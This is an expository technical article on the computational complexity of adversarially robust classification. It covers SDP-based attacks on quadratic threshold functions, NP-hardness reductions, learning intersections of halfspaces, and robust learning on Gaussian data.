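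Otherwise, the procedure turns the vectors back into numbers. It draws a random Gaussian vector ζ perpendicular to v₀ and sets

uᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, v₀⟩ + ⟨vᵢ, ζ⟩.

The average of uᵢuⱼ over ζ is ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, so the average value of the quadratic function equals the program's maximum. At least a constant fraction of draws match or exceed that average. But uᵢ can exceed r, and the largest of the n Gaussian coordinates is of order √(log n) times r.

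The classifier that answers + when −u₁u₂ − u₂u₃ − u₁u₃ is at least 1.2 labels the input 0 as −. An adversary with radius 1 can raise this sum to at most 1, the value from the largest cut of a triangle, so the classifier is robust at 0 for that radius. The semidefinite program can choose three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. Each inner product is then −1/2 and the sum is 1.5, so the program can't certify robustness at radius 1. A random draw based on these vectors can give u = (1.5, −0.75, −0.75), which raises the sum to 1.69 and changes the label, but this perturbation has radius 1.5. Because the largest sum grows with the square of the radius, the program certifies robustness up to a radius of about 0.89, while the classifier is robust up to about 1.10.

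If some degree-2 polynomial threshold function is robustly correct on all the data at radius r, the ellipsoid method with this attack finds one whose robust error is at most ε at radius r/O(√(log n)). If the constants are one, the radius shrinks by a factor of 2.6 for 784 pixels. Then, if some degree-2 function withstands changes of 0.1 per pixel, the learner would find one that withstands changes of about 0.04. For halfspaces, the same framework does not reduce the radius.

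The paper takes its bound on the number of examples from a theorem of Cullina and colleagues, which covers perturbation balls. Once products become coordinates, the perturbation sets are no longer balls, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. A cruder count still gives a polynomial bound. If the learner writes each of D coefficients with b bits, it has at most 2^(bD) possible outputs, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of that count.

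Awasthi and colleagues also adapted the attack to neural networks with one hidden layer, where they have no general guarantee. They adversarially trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on images of handwritten digits, then compared their attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 with the usual one, which takes repeated gradient steps. Their attack succeeded on 244 of 800 random test images where the gradient attack had failed, and on 297 of 300 where it had worked. Each attempt with their attack took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. Measuring robustness with the gradient attack alone overestimated it for this network. This can't happen with a halfspace, because the margin formula gives its robustness exactly.

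### Why the full radius is hard

Awasthi and colleagues proved that the loss of radius is partly unavoidable. The simplest of their reductions starts from a number β and a quadratic p(x) = Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ with no squared terms. It is NP-hard to decide whether p exceeds β anywhere on the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ. The reduction adds one input coordinate z and builds a sample on which only the classifier sgn(z − p(x)) can be robust.

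1. Draw a random point x far from the origin and set z = p(x).
2. Let s be the vector of signs of the gradient of p at x. Add the example (x − rs, z + r) with label + and the example (x + rs, z − r) with label −.
3. Repeat both steps for more than (n + 1)² random points.
4. Add the example (0, r²β + r) with label +.

The two examples in a pair differ by exactly 2r in every coordinate, so their perturbation balls touch at one corner, which is the point (x, z). A robust classifier has to be positive on one ball and negative on the other, which forces its polynomial to be zero at the corner. This is a linear equation in the polynomial's coefficients. Enough random points leave only z − p(x) and its multiples. (The argument needs an adversary that stays strictly inside radius r, because otherwise it could reach the corner itself.)

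Whether the classifier is robust then depends on the example from step 4. The adversary can lower z to r²β and raise p(x) to r² times its maximum on the cube, so the classifier is robust if that maximum is below β and not robust if it is above β.

Let p(x) = x₁x₂ and r = 1. At x = (3, 2), z = 6 and both components of the gradient are positive. The pair of examples is (2, 1, 7) with label + and (4, 3, 5) with label −. On the ball around the first, z is at least 6 and x₁x₂ is at most 6. On the ball around the second, z is at most 6 and x₁x₂ is at least 6. The maximum of x₁x₂ on the cube [−1, 1]² is 1. For β = 1.5, the last example is (0, 0, 2.5), and the adversary can lower the score z − x₁x₂ only to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. For β = 0.5, the last example is (0, 0, 1.5), and the adversary can lower the score to 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

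If NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a sample has a degree-2 PTF that is perfectly robust at radius r. Awasthi and colleagues repeat the decisive example many times to show that it is also hard to distinguish samples with a perfectly robust PTF from samples on which every PTF has robust error above any chosen constant below one quarter.

Another reduction shows hardness even if the learner is tested at a radius smaller by a factor of (log n)^(c/2), for some constant c > 0. It uses about n² fixed points to force the coefficients to be close to the intended ones instead of exactly equal. This needs the stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, even randomized ones. Closing the gap between this factor and the algorithm's √(log n) would mean settling how well one can approximate quadratic programs, a long-standing open problem.

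These theorems cover a learner that either returns a robust classifier or reports that it found none, and Awasthi and colleagues describe the consequence in those terms. They don't cover a learner that only has to succeed when a robust classifier exists. In the reduction above, such a learner can find the corners, solve the linear equations and return sgn(z − p(x)) in polynomial time. This classifier is robust on the sample if any degree-2 PTF is, but the learner can't quickly check whether it is robust. The paper's appendix also states a version in which a robust PTF is guaranteed to exist, but the reduction doesn't prove it.

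In ordinary learning this distinction hardly matters, because a learner can check its output with one pass over the sample. The same is true of robust learning of halfspaces. For quadratic boundaries, the hardness that Awasthi and colleagues prove comes from the difficulty of this check.

### Tasks designed to separate the two problems

Earlier constructions made robust learning hard in a stronger sense, but on artificial data. Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn designed classification tasks that a learner with unlimited computing time can learn robustly from polynomially many examples, but that no efficient learner can, either under their assumptions or within the statistical query model.

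The construction encodes the label in two places. One coordinate equals 0.01 times the label, so an ordinary learner can read the label from it. The other coordinates contain a pattern that also determines the label, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish that pattern from random noise. An adversary with radius 0.01 can set the first coordinate to zero, leaving only the hidden pattern. Diakonikolas and colleagues also used a coordinate that carries the label in their hardness proof for halfspaces at radius 0.5, but the hard part there was combinatorial rather than cryptographic.

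Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan extended these results in 2019, using standard assumptions such as the difficulty of learning parities from noisy labels. They also proved a converse, that a task of this kind can be used to build cryptographic tools such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. This suggests that cryptography is inherent to such tasks and not just to the proofs. Cryptographic structure also makes the tasks less natural, since there is no particular reason to expect it in photographs or medical records. Awasthi and colleagues point out that such examples leave open whether familiar classes of classifiers are robustly learnable.

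Monotone conjunctions are a familiar class of functions that output "yes" when certain input bits are all 1. Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade and colleagues showed in 2019 that no learner can robustly learn this class from polynomially many uniformly random n-bit inputs if the adversary may flip many more than log n bits.

Suppose the true rule requires 40 particular bits to be 1, and the adversary may flip up to 20 bits. A random input satisfies the rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no" and contain no information about which 40 bits matter. But with probability 56 per cent, a random input already has at least 20 of those bits equal to 1, and the adversary can flip the rest to satisfy the rule.

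This result comes from a different definition of robust error, which compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the perturbed input. The boundary is not curved. A conjunction of k bits is a halfspace, since it tests whether the sum of the bits is above k − 1/2. Learning is hard here because the examples lack the necessary information, not because of computing time. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the classifier that always answers "no" has robust error of about one in a trillion here.

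### Intersections of halfspaces

An intersection of k halfspaces labels an input + when it is on the positive side of all k flat boundaries. The positive region is a polyhedron, so this is perhaps the smallest change from a single halfspace. Checking robustness remains easy. For a positive example, the adversary needs to cross only the nearest boundary. For a negative example, the learner can find the distance to the polyhedron by solving a convex program.

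Learning is the hard part, even without an adversary. A negative example violates at least one of the k conditions, but the label doesn't say which, so the examples no longer translate into linear inequalities. Finding two halfspaces whose intersection fits the data is already NP-hard. An improper learner may do better, and Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, gave one for data with a margin ρ, which roughly means that every input lies at least ρ from the k boundaries. In n dimensions, its running time is

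2^O(√(n log(1/ρ) log k)) · poly(k, 1/ε, 1/ρ).

Earlier algorithms had running-time bounds exponential in the number of halfspaces k or in the inverse margin 1/ρ. When k and 1/ρ are polynomial in n, those bounds are exponential in n.

The algorithm repeatedly looks for one halfspace that cuts off some of the negative examples and almost none of the positive ones.

1. Draw a large sample of positive examples and a small sample of negative ones.
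2. Pick a random halfspace that has all of these positive examples on one side and all of the negative ones on the other, if one exists.
3. Keep it if it does noticeably better than guessing. Otherwise, start again.

At least one of the k target halfspaces excludes at least 1/k of the negative examples, so it excludes all M sampled negative examples with probability at least k^(−M). When that happens, the margin implies that every weight vector within distance ρ of the target's also separates the two samples, which gives a random choice many good halfspaces to find. A larger M makes a useless halfspace less likely to separate the samples, but it also makes the target halfspace less likely to exclude every negative example. The best balance is M of order √(n log(1/ρ)/log k). For n = 784, ρ = 0.1 and k = 10, this is about 32 negative examples and 10³² attempts. Standard boosting then combines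 many of these weak classifiers into an accurate one.

For a single halfspace with margin 0.1, the Perceptron needs at most 100 updates. Learning an intersection of halfspaces takes longer, and most of the extra time is unavoidable. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2007 that statistical query algorithms need time 2^Ω̃(√n) to learn an intersection of √n halfspaces with a margin of one over a polynomial in n. Stefan Tiegel later proved a similar limit for all efficient algorithms, under assumptions about lattice problems.

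These results all concern plain error. The lower bounds also apply to robust learners, but the algorithm's guarantee does not, because it doesn't ensure that inputs lie away from the learned classifier's boundary. Patel and Vempala also give a version of the algorithm for data in which some negative inputs lie within ρ of the polyhedron. It outputs an intersection of halfspaces whose plain error is at most ε plus the fraction of such inputs, and whose robust error is at least easy to measure.

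### Robust functions of any shape on Gaussian data

The hardness proofs for quadratic boundaries use specially constructed data points. Lange and colleagues proved in November 2026 that, on Gaussian data, a learner can output a robust classifier that matches the accuracy of any other robust classifier, whatever the shape of the other classifier's boundary.

Their result covers every classifier whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every ℓ2 radius r, where K is the classifier's boundary profile. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, K is 0.8 for a halfspace through the origin and about 1.1 for a sphere centered at the origin that contains half of the inputs. Allowing curved boundaries matters because, when the labels mark whether an input is inside this sphere, every halfspace is wrong on almost half of the data.

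Let opt_K be the smallest plain error of any classifier with boundary profile K, for K ≥ 1. The labels may be arbitrary. With high probability, the learner's output satisfies

plain error ≤ opt_K + ε and boundary volume ≤ O(Kr),

so its robust error is at most opt_K + ε + O(Kr). The running time is

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴).

This was largely known without the requirement of a robust output. Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that polynomial regression learns any class of classifiers with small Gaussian surface area, defined as half the limit of the ratio of boundary volume to r as r goes to zero. A 2026 paper by Lucas Pesenti, Lucas Slot and Manuel Wiedmer reduced the running time to d^Õ(K²/ε²). But the regression output need not be robust, and the local corrector that makes it robust for halfspaces would erase thin positive regions here.

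### An extra coordinate for distance

Limiting the boundary volume directly would require computing the polynomial's range on the ball of radius r around each input, which is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a. Q(x, 0) is the prediction at x, while Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) serve as upper and lower limits for the predictions on the ball around x.

These limits are valid if Q satisfies one condition at every point:

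‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a.

In words, increasing a slightly raises Q at least as much as moving x the same distance in any direction. This is enough because, if y is within distance r of x, then on the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), x moves at most one unit for each unit that a falls. The fall in a lowers Q at the rate ∂Q/∂a, and the movement of x raises it at a rate of at most ‖∇ₓQ‖₂, which is no larger, so Q never increases along the line. Hence Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument on the line from (x, −r) to (y, 0) gives Q(y, 0) ≥ Q(x, −r).

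For a halfspace with boundary x₁ = 0, a suitable function is Q(x, a) = Φ((x₁ + a)/0.1), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This makes both sides of the condition equal. The table uses r = 0.05 and a classifier that outputs + when the prediction is at least 0.5.

| x₁ | Prediction Q(x, 0) | Lower limit Q(x, −r) | Upper limit Q(x, r) | Certified robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
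| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.93 | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.76 | no |

The training data say nothing about a, since each example only has an input and a label. The learner doesn't need such data, because the condition makes the limits valid for any Q that satisfies it. It only has to find a Q whose limits are close together on average. With labels written as 0 and 1, the program minimizes the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| subject to two constraints:

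- the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is at most a constant times Kr;
- the gradient condition holds.

Both constraints are convex in the coefficients of Q, and neither involves searching over balls. A random threshold between 0 and 1 falls between the two limits at x with probability at most their difference, so the first constraint bounds the average boundary volume after rounding. According to the paper, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed this use of an extra coordinate.

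Any classifier f with profile K has a natural Q. Let B(x, a) be 1 if x belongs to f's positive region after that region grows outwards by a, or shrinks by |a| if a is negative. Then B(x, r) and B(x, −r) differ exactly on the inputs within r of the boundary, so their average difference is at most Kr. This works even if the positive region is a very thin band. B jumps from 0 to 1, so Lange and colleagues smooth it by averaging over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and then approximate the result by a polynomial of degree k.

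### The price of a valid certificate

The smoothed B satisfies the gradient condition everywhere, but its polynomial approximation violates it slightly in some places, so the program limits the average squared violation instead of forbidding violations. Because a small average could still hide a large violation near some input, the learner smooths Q once more before using it. A violation anywhere in the ball around x then also contributes to the noisy average at x, though its contribution may be weaker by a factor exponential in r²/σ². If the average violation is small enough to offset this factor, the limits at x, each widened by r, are valid for all but a fraction Kr/4 of the inputs.

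The running time follows from two requirements.

- Smoothing changes the classifier's answers on a fraction of about Kσ of the inputs. Keeping this below ε requires σ of order ε/K.
- The error of the polynomial approximation shrinks like exp(−σ²k). Pushing it below exp(−r²/σ²) requires a degree k of about r²/σ⁴, and even without an adversary k must be about 1/σ².

Setting σ = ε/K gives a degree of K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. This degree is the exponent of d in the running time. The table shows the two terms for K = 1 and ε = 0.1, with constants and logarithms set to one.

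| Radius r | Exponent without robustness, K²/ε² | Extra exponent for robustness, K⁴r²/ε⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 900 |

When Kr is at most of order ε, robustness increases the exponent by at most constant and logarithmic factors. The running time then nearly matches the lower bound d^Ω(K²/ε²) for statistical query algorithms, which holds even for learners whose output need not be robust. The extra term matters only when the target plain error exceeds opt_K by much less than the boundary volume Kr, and no one has shown that the term is necessary there. If only robust error matters, there is little reason to make ε smaller than Kr, and ε = Kr gives robust error opt_K + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²).

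The last step, which turns the polynomial into a classifier, needs three thresholds instead of the four in the earlier method for halfspaces, because it tracks only the error and the chance that a threshold falls between the two limits. The division into regions uses up to 24 parallel cuts. In the written proof, these cuts alone may add about 19r to the boundary volume, compared with 0.8r for a single halfspace, so the bound is not very informative unless r is well below 0.05.

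Lange and colleagues list the boundary profiles of several familiar classes. The last two columns of the table omit constants, and the third also omits logarithmic factors. The lower bounds are for ordinary agnostic learning with statistical queries.

| Class | Boundary profile K | Exponent of d when Kr is of order ε | Exponent in the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
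| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/ε² | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/ε² |
| Boxes with sides parallel to the axes | √(log d) | (log d)/ε² | log(1/ε) |
| Boolean functions of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² | m²/ε² |
| Convex sets | d^(1/4) | √d/ε² | √d/(log d) + 1/ε² |

For intersections of polynomially many halfspaces, the exponent is of order (log d)/ε², so the running time is quasi-polynomial for constant ε. This is far less than the 2^Õ(√n) running time of Patel and Vempala's algorithm, which has to handle arbitrary data with a margin. For Boolean functions of m halfspaces, the 2026 proper learner for Gaussian data is also automatically robust. However, its error guarantee is relative only to the best classifier of that form, whereas the benchmark opt_K also includes every other classifier with the same profile.

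The theorem implies that for any function f in the class with boundary profile K, however hard f is to compute, there is a robust classifier that agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of Gaussian inputs and can be evaluated in time d^Õ(K²/ε⁴).

### What happens without Gaussian data

Both results cover some quadratic boundaries, since a ball is a degree-2 PTF, but their different assumptions explain the contrast. Awasthi and colleagues prove hardness for arbitrary data, ℓ∞ perturbations and learners that must output a degree-2 PTF. Lange and colleagues assume Gaussian data and ℓ2 perturbations and let the learner output a more complicated classifier.

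No algorithm can learn a class this broad without some assumption about the data. Suppose the inputs are exponentially many points, all far apart. Every labelling of them gives a robust classifier, because one can extend each point's label to a ball around it. A learner that has seen polynomially many of the points has no information about the labels of the others.

Lange and colleagues extend their theorem to isotropic distributions whose density falls off at least as fast as that of some Gaussian in every direction, a property called strong log-concavity. The extension depends on a polynomial approximation result that Pierre Bizeul and Bo'az Klartag had announced. It does not cover the uniform distribution on a cube, whose density is flat, but the repaired polynomial for halfspaces from 2025 does.

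A different approach drops the assumption about the data and starts from an existing classifier. Lange and colleagues describe a 2026 manuscript by Yang Cai, Katerina Mamali and others on "testable sanitization". The algorithm receives samples from the data and a classifier claimed to have small boundary volume. It must either reject the classifier or produce a similar one that does have small boundary volume, and it must not reject if the claim is true.

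This works for any distribution, but the corrected classifier is robust only at a radius about √d times smaller than the one in the original claim, or 28 times smaller for images with 784 pixels. According to Lange and colleagues, the manuscript shows that this loss is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, without assumptions on the data. The corrected classifier also has to query the original one each time it labels an input.
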